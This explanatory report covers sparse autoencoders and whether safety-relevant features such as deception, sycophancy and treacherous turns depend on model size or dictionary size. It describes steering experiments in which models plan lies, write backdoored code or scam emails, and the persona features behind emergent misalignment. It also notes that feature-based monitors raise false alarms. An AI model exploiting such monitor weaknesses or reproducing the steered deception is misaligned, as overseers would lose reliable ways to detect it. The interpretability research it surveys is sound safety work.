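# Model size and dictionary size: what makes abstract safety-relevant features appear in sparse autoencoders

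## What a sparse autoencoder shows, and the two sizes that can change it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers that a language model computes partway through producing its output, and rebuilds that list by combining a few components from a very large stock. Many of the components respond to something a person can name, such as a city, a programming error, or flattery. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how models compute their outputs.

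Safety researchers took an interest in sparse autoencoders because some components respond to text about lying, power-seeking, bias or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The richest published sets of these components came from large models, but also from very large autoencoders, whose size the analyst chooses. These sets alone therefore don't show that larger models have more value-related concepts.

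### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts its text. For each token the model carries a vector, an ordered list of numbers, up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

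Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) term transforms what is already there. Every layer adds to the same running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation vector, and the number of entries in that vector is the activation width. Width tends to grow with model size. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of sparse autoencoders for the Qwen family of models, lists widths of 2,048 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 4,096 for one with 8 billion and 5,120 for one with 27 billion.

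A single number in the residual stream seldom means anything by itself. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that represents the world's cities, chemical elements and programming errors plausibly needs more. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed, in small artificial networks, how a model could represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so long as few of the concepts occur together. This is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, since a measurement along one direction also picks up part of whatever lies along neighbouring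 directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two concepts share one dimension. As the concepts become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Both ideas are still hypotheses for large language models. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to the linear hypothesis and note that autoencoders can recover interpretable components even where no superposition exists. Nobody has an independent count of the concepts in a large model, so nobody can check an autoencoder's size against the number of concepts it should find.

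Researchers use "feature" for both a direction inside the model and the autoencoder component meant to capture it. This report distinguishes the two because the dispute is about how well they match. Here, a "feature" is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, together with its direction. A "concept" is the thing in the world or in text, and the "subject model" is the language model under study.

### The autoencoder and its loss

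Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, used the standard form. Let $x$ be an activation vector of width $D$, and let the autoencoder have $F$ features. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The vector $w_i$ is the direction along which feature $i$ measures the activation, $b_i$ is an offset that works as a threshold, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

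$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes and $b$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the features, and the analyst sets its weight $\lambda$. Each activation is multiplied by the length of its direction $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, without making the features any sparser.

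*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's counterpart study on GPT-4, dropped the sparsity penalty. Its TopK encoder keeps the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero, and training minimizes reconstruction error alone. This lets the analyst set the number of active features directly and avoids the penalty's shrinking of all activations.

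A toy case with invented numbers and labels shows the arithmetic. Take an activation width of four and three features with directions of length one: "legal language" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "praise" at (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and "insincerity" at (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). A token in a flattering legal letter might have the activation

$$2\,(1,0,0,0) + 5\,(0,0.6,0.8,0) + 1\,(0,0,0.6,0.8) = (2,\ 3,\ 4.6,\ 0.8)$$

The directions for praise and insincerity overlap, with a dot product of 0.48. Measuring the activation along the insincerity direction therefore gives 3.4 instead of the true amount, 1, because 2.4 comes from the praise. An offset of −2.4 in the encoder corrects this, but it would also hide faint insincerity on a token without praise.

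Suppose the analyst's autoencoder had too small a dictionary to include the insincerity feature. Its best reconstruction would be 2 parts legal language and 5.48 parts praise, which leaves about 2 per cent of the vector's squared length unexplained. The analyst would see a good reconstruction and no sign of insincerity, even though the subject model had not changed.

### What the analyst sets, and what the analyst reads off

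Researchers also call the set of features a dictionary, so $F$ is the dictionary size. The expansion factor is $F$ divided by the activation width. For example, about 32,000 features on a width of 2,048 give a factor of 16. The L0 is the average number of features active on a token, which is 3 for the single token in the toy case.

A dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many features it uses, because some never fire. Researchers usually count a feature as dead if it does not fire over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues note that Anthropic's largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only 12 million were alive. Their own had 16 million, of which 7 per cent were dead. That left close to 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which was about twice the nominal size.

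Reconstruction error is not enough to determine which of two dictionaries of different sizes is better. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning each its own feature, but it would reveal nothing about structure.

Features come out of training without names. Because there can be thousands or millions of them, analysts usually have another language model read passages where a feature fires strongly and write a short description, called an automated label. These labels tend to be too broad. For example, one feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every instance of "stop" still got a high score. Gao and colleagues found that such failures become more severe as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific, which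 makes it harder to compare label counts across dictionaries of different sizes.

Such a label describes only when a feature fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as an encoder direction that detects something and a decoder direction that writes something back, and argue that either may be meaningful without the other. Analysts commonly test the decoder direction by steering, which means setting the feature's activation by hand and observing the model's output. The simplest version replaces the model's activation $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

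Even a well-labelled, steerable feature comes from one training run. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining with a different random seed often preserves fewer than half of the features, and the rare, context-specific ones vary most. Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points have scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A list of features is therefore evidence about the subject model, but it falls short of a full inventory.

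### Two explanations for one observation

Suppose an analyst finds 40 features about deception in a small model and 400 in a large one. The large model may draw distinctions that the small one does not, or the analyst may have trained a dictionary with ten times as many features on the large model and would have found nearly as many deception features in the small one with a dictionary of that size. The analyst could write "larger models have richer value features" in either case.

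Model size affects what the model represents and its activation width. The analyst's budget affects the dictionary size, the number of tokens used to train the autoencoder, and the effort that goes into labelling and searching. All of these affect the final list of features. Because budget and model size are correlated, their effects are hard to separate.

Model size and dictionary size tend to rise together partly because large dictionaries take so much compute to train. Templeton and colleagues say that, at a fixed activation width, compute scales with the number of features times the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows as roughly the 0.6 power of the number of features. A dictionary ten times larger therefore takes about forty times the compute, and the organisations with that much compute are mostly the ones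 with large models to study. OpenAI's team also chose very large dictionaries because they expected that a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 would need many features to describe it. That is a sensible way to plan a study of one model, but it links the two sizes in the data before anyone has looked at a feature.

Smaller projects routinely change model size and dictionary size together. *Qwen-Scope* keeps the expansion factor at 16 for all its dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token), so the dictionary grows from about 32,000 features for the smallest model to 80,000 for the largest. The largest is also the only one it studies in an instruction-tuned version, which adds a third difference. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that feature count "scales meaningfully with model size" across models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, but it also lets the number of active features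 per token rise with the activation width. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 features on one model and 12,288 on another, and acknowledges the mismatch as a confound. It argues that the structure it found is too specific to the architecture to come from dictionary size. That may be right, but using dictionaries of the same size would have been a better way to address the confound.

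An effect of model size can also be mistaken for an effect of dictionary size. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines a new way of scoring features, whose advantage over the usual method was first attributed to dictionary size. The paper compares autoencoders trained on three Qwen3 models, of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, at expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16. The average advantage was 5.3, 11.7 and 9.2 per cent from the smallest model to the largest. Across the three expansion factors it was 9.4, 8.9 and 7.9 per cent, and those differences were within noise. The paper withdraws the earlier explanation and credits model size. The experiment shows that the effects of model size and dictionary size can be separated at modest scale, though it did not examine features related to values or deception.

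The answer matters because laboratories already offer these tools for safety work. Google DeepMind (2025) presents its autoencoders as a means of studying, among other things, discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, supply them for five sizes of one model family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Someone who wants to know whether alignment is keeping pace with capability might count the honesty or deception features in each generation of models. If the dictionaries grew as well, that alone could explain a rising count. If the dictionary size stayed fixed, a flat count could hide real growth, since a larger model may need more features for an equally faithful description. Another limit applies whatever the dictionary, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually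 lying are different things, as Templeton and colleagues warn.

### Three things that "richer" can mean

The loosest sense is a larger number of features. A larger dictionary can raise this number without any change to the model, provided that enough of the new features stay alive. In Anthropic's study, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest. If a dictionary grows tenfold and its deception features only triple, their number rises but their share of the dictionary falls, so accurate reports of the count and the share could show opposite trends.

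"Richer" may instead mean that the features cover more concepts. Measuring this requires a list of concepts drawn up beforehand, so that the analyst can calculate what share of them have a dedicated feature. Eleven features for San Francisco still count as one covered concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) provides evidence that adding features does not always improve the match to human concepts. It compared features of CLIP, an image model, with concepts that people had marked in pictures. On photographs of birds, the match peaked at 512 features for one type of autoencoder and 256 for another, then declined, even with a correction for dictionary size. On a more varied collection of everyday scenes, the match for the same two types held steady or kept improving. How far extra features help seems to depend on how much there is to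 find, though results from one image model are weak evidence for a rule about language models.

When people talk about values, they usually have abstraction in mind. A feature for the word "lie" is less abstract than one that fires on deceit in several languages and in both stories and discussions of ethics. Model size is a more plausible cause of this abstraction than dictionary size, because a wider dictionary can expose an abstraction that the model computes but can't create one. Templeton and colleagues expected to find features with more depth in Claude 3 Sonnet because it was much larger than the one-layer network in their earlier work, and they went looking for them. That was a reasonable start, but it doesn't show what an equally determined search would have found in a mid-sized model.

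The usual quality scores don't help with this last sense either. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found similar average interpretability at all the dictionary sizes it compared, including dictionaries with fewer features than the activation had dimensions. Such scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature fires, so a feature for the word "lie" can score very well.

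## What laboratories have reported, and with which dictionaries

In Anthropic's May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues named about a hundred safety-relevant features, meaning features whose labels refer to something connected with harm by AI. They trained three dictionaries of different sizes but studied only that model, so their results give limited evidence about what a larger dictionary adds and none about what a larger model adds.

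### One model and three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers, so training the autoencoder takes less compute. The residual stream also sums the outputs of earlier layers, so it collects concepts that the model spreads across several of them. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. They thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

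The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features (labelled 1M, 4M and 34M in the paper), of which about 2, 35 and 65 per cent respectively were dead. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had less than 12 times as many alive features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. A concept represented in the unexplained variance would be missing from any list of features, as insincerity was in the toy case.

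Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet or the width of its activations, so outsiders can only estimate the expansion factors. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, estimated that the width was at most 30,000. On that estimate, the factor was at least 33 for the smallest dictionary and more than 1,100 for the largest. Anthropic's previous study, on a one-layer network, had mostly used a factor of 8, so both the model and the dictionary's size relative to the activation width increased between the two studies.

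The text used to train an autoencoder also matters. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on text similar to part of the model's pretraining data, without images or chat-format conversations, although the model itself was the fine-tuned version then in use. One commenter on the forum post described an autoencoder trained only on chess data, whose features were all about chess. A dictionary trained on text that rarely includes an assistant talking to a user may likewise have few features for the ways assistants mislead users, whatever its size.

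### Features from the smallest and the largest dictionary

Nobody can read through millions of features, so Templeton and colleagues searched for the ones that interested them. Usually they wrote a prompt about a concept and checked which features fired most strongly. They often combined several prompts and discarded any feature that also fired on a contrasting one. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, for instance about AIs pretending to be good. They also looked at features whose directions were close to that of a feature they had already found, and at features with a large estimated effect on the model's output. The paper credits eight people with finding the safety-relevant features, so the list depends on how hard they looked and what they thought to look for, as well as on what the dictionary contains.

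The 1M dictionary contained features for sycophantic praise, secrecy, internal conflict, and openness and honesty. It also had one for AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control, which was among the features that fired most strongly when a user asked the model about itself. Two more responded to security vulnerabilities and errors in code.

The 34M dictionary contained features for treacherous turns (revealing one's true aims when the moment is right), biding time and hiding strength, self-improving AI, influence and manipulation, and awareness of gender bias in professions. Others responded to backdoors in code, biological weapons, scam emails and sarcastic praise. The paper names no safety-relevant features from the 4M dictionary, though it names several for famous people, such as Abraham Lincoln.

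The features from the smallest dictionary are at least as abstract as those from the largest. The code error feature fired on mistakes in Python, C and Scheme, including division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on a typo in ordinary English. The feature for security vulnerabilities also fired on pictures of people getting around security measures, even though the autoencoder had trained only on text. Some of the 34M features are much narrower, such as those for smallpox and for a computer game about making paperclips. Finding abstract safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore did not require a dictionary of 34 million features. Whether it required 1 million is unknown, because Anthropic reported no smaller dictionary.

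An appendix lists 90 features potentially relevant to safety, with short descriptions that are mostly the work of a Claude model. Counting them by dictionary gives the following:

| Category in the appendix | From the 1M dictionary | From the 34M dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | 1 | 13 |
| Software exploits and vulnerabilities | 2 | 1 |
| Toxicity, hate and abuse | 0 | 6 |
| Power-seeking behaviour | 5 | 2 |
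| Dangers of artificial intelligence | 0 | 11 |
| Dangerous or criminal behaviour | 4 | 7 |
| Weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks | 2 | 12 |
| Deception and social manipulation | 1 | 9 |
| Situational awareness | 5 | 0 |
| Representations of self | 0 | 6 |
| Politics | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 68 |

On these totals, the larger dictionary has about three times as many safety-relevant features, but only about a quarter as many per million alive features. Neither figure is a sound basis for conclusions, because the table mostly reflects where people looked. If the appendix were a fair sample, moving to the larger dictionary would remove all the features for situational awareness and more than half of those for power-seeking. The row for the dangers of AI suggests that the 1M dictionary had no features on that subject, but the feature for AI escaping human control came from that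 dictionary.

The names in such a list also make features sound more specific than they may be. To check the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Anthropic had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand of its activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (text that the feature cleanly identifies). The strongest activations were nearly all on text about the bridge, but weaker ones were also on text about other monuments and other subjects. The forum post concluded from Anthropic's own chart that when the feature is active, the text typically has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker activations are less specific, and say that the strongest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. Both points are fair, but if a deception feature behaves the same way, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the feature fired would raise mostly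 false alarms.

### Do the same features turn up in both dictionaries?

The forum post also used the appendix to test whether sparse autoencoders find the same features consistently. For each of the 22 features listed from the 1M dictionary, the author looked for a related one among those listed from the 34M dictionary. Seven had a counterpart. For example, "discussion of biological weapons / warfare" matched a feature for biological weapons, viruses and bioweapons. The other 15 had none, including those for political revolution, phishing attacks and spying on someone without their knowledge. The author concluded that the method does not find a consistent set of features, so whether it finds a particular important one might depend on the random seed.

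A commenter objected to treating Anthropic's list as exhaustive, and was 80 per cent confident that someone with access to Anthropic's feature browser could find counterparts in the 34M dictionary for at least some of the missing features. The author accepted that this was plausible, but wondered how Anthropic had found its features, since some of the pairs matched so neatly.

The objection is persuasive, because the paper describes features from the 34M dictionary that its appendix leaves out, such as those for influence and manipulation and for gender bias awareness. The matching also took a lot of judgement. The author paired "villainous plots to take over the world" with "expressions of desire to seize power", which is a generous match. But the author found nothing for betrayal and double-crossing, although the feature for treacherous turns would have been a reasonable candidate. Seven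 out of 22 is therefore weak evidence that the larger dictionary lost anything.

The appendix also doesn't show how many of the 68 features from the 34M dictionary had a related feature in the 1M dictionary. That number would help test whether larger dictionaries contain new safety-relevant concepts. Anthropic could have checked by comparing feature directions across the dictionaries. It did so for a few neighbourhoods, including the one around the internal conflict feature, where it found related features for balancing trade-offs, legal conflict, reluctance and guilt, but it did not report how many of the safety-relevant features recurred.

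### What steering added

For their steering experiments, Templeton and colleagues split each activation $x$ into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They then set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value $c$ and added the error back unchanged. Only one term in the sum changes, so if the feature's direction $d_i$ has length one, the new activation is

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

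They made this change at every token and let the rest of the model run as usual. The value $c$ is normally a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the training text.

Several results concerned honesty. In one test, the user asked the model to forget a word, and the model replied that it had, although this kind of network cannot do so. The internal conflict feature was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised it to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising the openness and honesty feature also produced a truthful answer. When the secrecy feature was set to five times its maximum, the model used a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning, to plan a lie to the user.

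The sycophantic praise feature had an equally clear effect. A user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model pointed out that the saying was old. With the feature set to five times its maximum, it called the user an unmatched genius. All four features came from the 1M dictionary.

Other examples came from the 34M dictionary. Raising the backdoor feature led the model to write code that opened a port and passed on user input. With the scam email feature at ten times its maximum, the model wrote an email asking for money, which it otherwise refused to do. With the gender bias feature at five times its maximum, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns and then discussed the history of the profession. This last result shows that a label can be an imprecise guide to a feature's effect, since a feature for awareness of bias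 made the answer both more stereotyped and more explicit about the stereotype.

These experiments show that the feature directions affect the model's output, but they don't show how the model behaves in normal use. Steering usually required pushing a feature beyond any value it reached on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because several related features normally fire together, while steering changes only one. In an extreme case, they raised a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, and the model alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of itself. They describe this as forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist. The paper presents its steering results as individual transcripts, without success rates over a set of prompts, so readers can't compare how well features from the two dictionaries steer the model.

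Researchers can also steer without a dictionary, by averaging the activations for a few examples of a concept, subtracting the average for contrasting examples, and adding the difference to the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues tried this on seven concepts for which feature steering had already worked. The simpler method did as well for two of them, gender bias and agreement, but failed for the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and self-improving AI. Choosing those concepts and using only a handful of examples favoured feature steering. The researchers partly acknowledge this by limiting their conclusion to situations with few examples. A dictionary's main advantage may be that it can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, as it did with internal conflict.

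### What the existence of such features implies

Templeton and colleagues caution that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's opinion of how dangerous models are. People already knew that models could behave deceptively or abusively when safety training was missing or a user had got around it. Pretraining text is also full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots, so a model that learns to predict such text can be expected to represent them. Templeton and colleagues consider it more useful to ask when the features activate, and they say their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety in practice.

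If features for deception and flattery exist because the training text is full of both, then representing them also helps a smaller model predict the same text. The smaller model may have less room for them and draw cruder distinctions, but finding a deception feature in a large model is no reason to think that a smaller one lacks it.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's main contribution, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), started from a behaviour rather than a list of concepts. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed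 inside the model.

Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, about an eighth as many as the one OpenAI had earlier trained on GPT-4, and exactly 64 were active on each token. They trained theirs on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, using activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o before any fine-tuning for chat. They expected the representations responsible for the effect to form during pretraining.

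The search had four steps:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original model with each one at the same strength.
3. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent.
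4. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, and read the texts on which those features fired most.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. In the main comparison, the increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature also responded to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it an unscrupulous character. It was more active on such a prompt than on a harmless one in 96 per cent of random pairs.

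When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score on the standard test was still zero. With a larger share of bad examples, the score rose too.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including nasty ones. Because a nasty character makes bad advice more likely, fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen that character, including its other habits. To check this, they steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the fine-tuning examples. Its predictions improved on all the sets of bad advice and got worse on nearly all the sets of good advice.

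The labels of the other nine features complicate any count of value-related features. Six concern sarcasm, directly or loosely, with labels such as "sarcastic advice", "understatement" and "scathing review", and three concern fiction and first-person narrative. A search of the labels for deception, sycophancy or power-seeking would have found none of the ten, although these features had the most control over whether the model gave malicious answers. The sarcasm features have related but not duplicate directions, so an analyst could count them as one concept or as several.

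Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their effect on one behaviour and did not test the more than two million others by steering, so the ten are not an inventory of what GPT-4o represents. They also describe their case as relatively easy, because they knew in advance what the misbehaviour was and could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief. They used one dictionary on one model, so they could not test whether a smaller dictionary would have contained the toxic persona feature or whether a smaller model would have had such a feature. The behaviour does not require a model as large as GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues cite another group's work, in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. Finding out whether a similar feature is responsible in that model would require a dictionary for it.

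### System cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. Anthropic has begun to include evidence from inside the model in its cards. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how internal representations changed during training, and what happened when researchers inhibited the representations of evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. Comparing stages of training keeps the model's size fixed, so any change must have another cause. For the alignment assessment in a later card, Anthropic experimented with interpretability methods including sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles.

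In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model to date. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a post-training snapshot of the model, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. It then used gradients to estimate which features most influenced the model's behaviour. The features include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass", and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

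Anthropic also used features to monitor the model during training. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts and relied on features for concepts such as deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). This is closer to what Templeton and colleagues asked for in 2024, because it records when features activate and not just whether they exist.

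Comparing these labels with the 2024 list does not show that the newer model has richer internal representations of scheming and guilt. Although "avoiding suspicion" sounds like a refinement of "secrecy", the 2024 dictionaries already had a feature for biding time and hiding strength, and one for guilt lay close to the internal conflict feature. The two studies also examined different depths, and in 2024 the researchers mostly searched with prompts about concepts that worried them, whereas the later work started from features that influenced particular behaviour. An agent that carries out long tasks on a computer gives analysts more behaviour to explain, which alone would lead them to new labels.

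Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces another way of reading activations, which turns them directly into text. The paper says of sparse autoencoders and similar tools that "they don't speak for themselves". If laboratories switch to such methods, later system cards may include fewer feature lists to compare.

### The reports side by side

Only the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet share a model, so only they allow a comparison of dictionary sizes with the model held constant. No two reports hold the dictionary constant while the model changes. The closest comparison is between the GPT-4o dictionary, which has 2.1 million features, and Anthropic's two smaller ones. Their sizes are similar, but OpenAI allowed 64 active features per token, while Anthropic's average was fewer than 300, and OpenAI trained its dictionary on the model before chat fine-tuning. The searches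 differed even more. One team looked for worrying concepts and the other for causes of a known behaviour, so they would have published different lists even if they had studied the same model with the same dictionary.

| Report | Subject model | Dictionary | Safety-relevant features named | Which size varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size not disclosed | 1,048,576 features, about 2% dead | Sycophantic praise, secrecy, internal conflict, openness and honesty, AI escaping human control | Dictionary only |
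| Templeton and colleagues | The same | 4,194,304 features, about 35% dead | None | Dictionary only |
| Templeton and colleagues | The same | 33,554,432 features, about 65% dead | Treacherous turns, biding time, self-improving AI, influence and manipulation, gender bias awareness | Dictionary only |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, size not disclosed | 2.1 million features, 64 active per token | Toxic persona, sarcastic advice and eight others that control misalignment | Neither |
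| *White-Box Interpretability* | Claude Mythos Preview | One, about two-thirds of the way through the model | Strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, security bypass, guilt and shame | Neither |

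## Which concepts a dictionary of a given size will show

When the subject model stays the same, a wider dictionary tends to add features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues measured this with their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and found a rule based only on how often a concept occurs in the autoencoder's training text and how many features are alive. The rule roughly predicts which concepts should appear because of dictionary size alone.

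### The completeness experiment

The experiment measured coverage, the share of a fixed list of concepts for which a dictionary has a dedicated feature. Templeton and colleagues tested each concept in three steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token.
2. They took the five features with the highest activations and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each one fires on.
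3. A human rater decided whether any description specifically gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

The rater was fairly strict. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one for such physicists, "especially" Feynman, just passed.

One list consisted of the London boroughs. The model could name all of them when asked, and tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

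To find out what decides whether a concept gets a feature, Templeton and colleagues then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single, fairly unambiguous word expresses and that varied widely in frequency. They estimated each frequency by searching text similar to the autoencoder's training data for the name with a space on either side. This count is crude because it includes the verb "lead" with the metal, as they point out, and would miss any name followed by a comma. Even so, elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that appeared rarely or never did not.

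### The frequency threshold

In each dictionary, the likelihood that a concept had a feature rose with its frequency. The frequency at which that likelihood passes 50 per cent is the dictionary's frequency threshold. In all three dictionaries it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features, and it was similar across the four categories. If $f$ is the number of times a concept occurs per token and $A$ is the number of alive features, the threshold lies where

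$$f \times A \approx 1$$

or a little lower. The product has a simple meaning: it is the number of times the concept should turn up in a stretch of text with as many tokens as the dictionary has alive features. When Templeton and colleagues plotted coverage against this product, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, in an S-shape on a logarithmic scale. The threshold is therefore the middle of a gradual rise, and some concepts on either side of it will defy the prediction.

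The following table applies the rule to concepts of three frequencies. The first row is for a dictionary of 16,384 features, a common size in work on small models, on the generous assumption that none are dead.

| Nominal dictionary size | Alive features | $f \times A$ at one in 500,000 tokens | At one in 5 million | At one in 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
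| 1,048,576 | 1.03 million | 2.06 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 4,194,304 | 2.73 million | 5.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 23.5 | 2.35 | 0.23 |

A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens is probably missing from Anthropic's smallest dictionary and probably present in its largest. The middle dictionary's value, 0.55, is close enough to the threshold that either result would be unsurprising. An analyst who found the concept only in the largest dictionary would learn nothing about Claude 3 Sonnet beyond what the rule already predicted.

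Dead features make a dictionary less useful for finding rare concepts than its nominal size suggests. The threshold of Anthropic's largest dictionary should be only about 11 times lower than that of its smallest, rather than the 32 times their nominal sizes imply. Templeton and colleagues expect a dictionary to need about a billion alive features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If 65 per cent of its features were dead, as in Anthropic's largest, it would need nearly 3 billion in total.

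Counting alive features also gets harder at this scale. A concept at the predicted threshold of Anthropic's largest dictionary would occur only 0.85 times on average in the 10-million-token sample used to identify dead features. If its occurrences were independent, it would have a 43 per cent chance of not appearing, and a working feature that fired only on that concept would then count as dead. Gao and colleagues note that their ten-million-token cutoff likewise sets a rough lower limit on how often a feature can fire. Most features probably fire on more than one exact name, which reduces the problem, but anyone applying the rule to a larger dictionary should count its alive features over a longer sample.

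### Why rarity and dictionary size might be linked

Templeton and colleagues suggest, in a footnote they call speculative, that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law. This is the common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item in a population is about $1/n$ as frequent as the first. The millionth most common concept would then be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If an autoencoder gave its features to concepts in order of frequency, one with $A$ alive features would get as far as the concept ranked $A$, whose frequency is

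$$f_A = \frac{f_1}{A}$$

where $f_1$ is the frequency of the most common concept. Ten times as many features would lower the threshold tenfold, which agrees with the measurements.

Training might favour common concepts because they contribute more to the average error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) makes this precise by treating training as a problem of allocation. An autoencoder has $N$ features to distribute, and it gives $n_i$ of them to concept $i$, which occurs with frequency $p_i$. The best distribution minimizes

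$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the error that remains on concept $i$ when it has $n_i$ features. In the simplest case, every concept needs exactly one feature and causes the same error without it. The solution is then to cover the $N$ most common concepts and ignore the rest.

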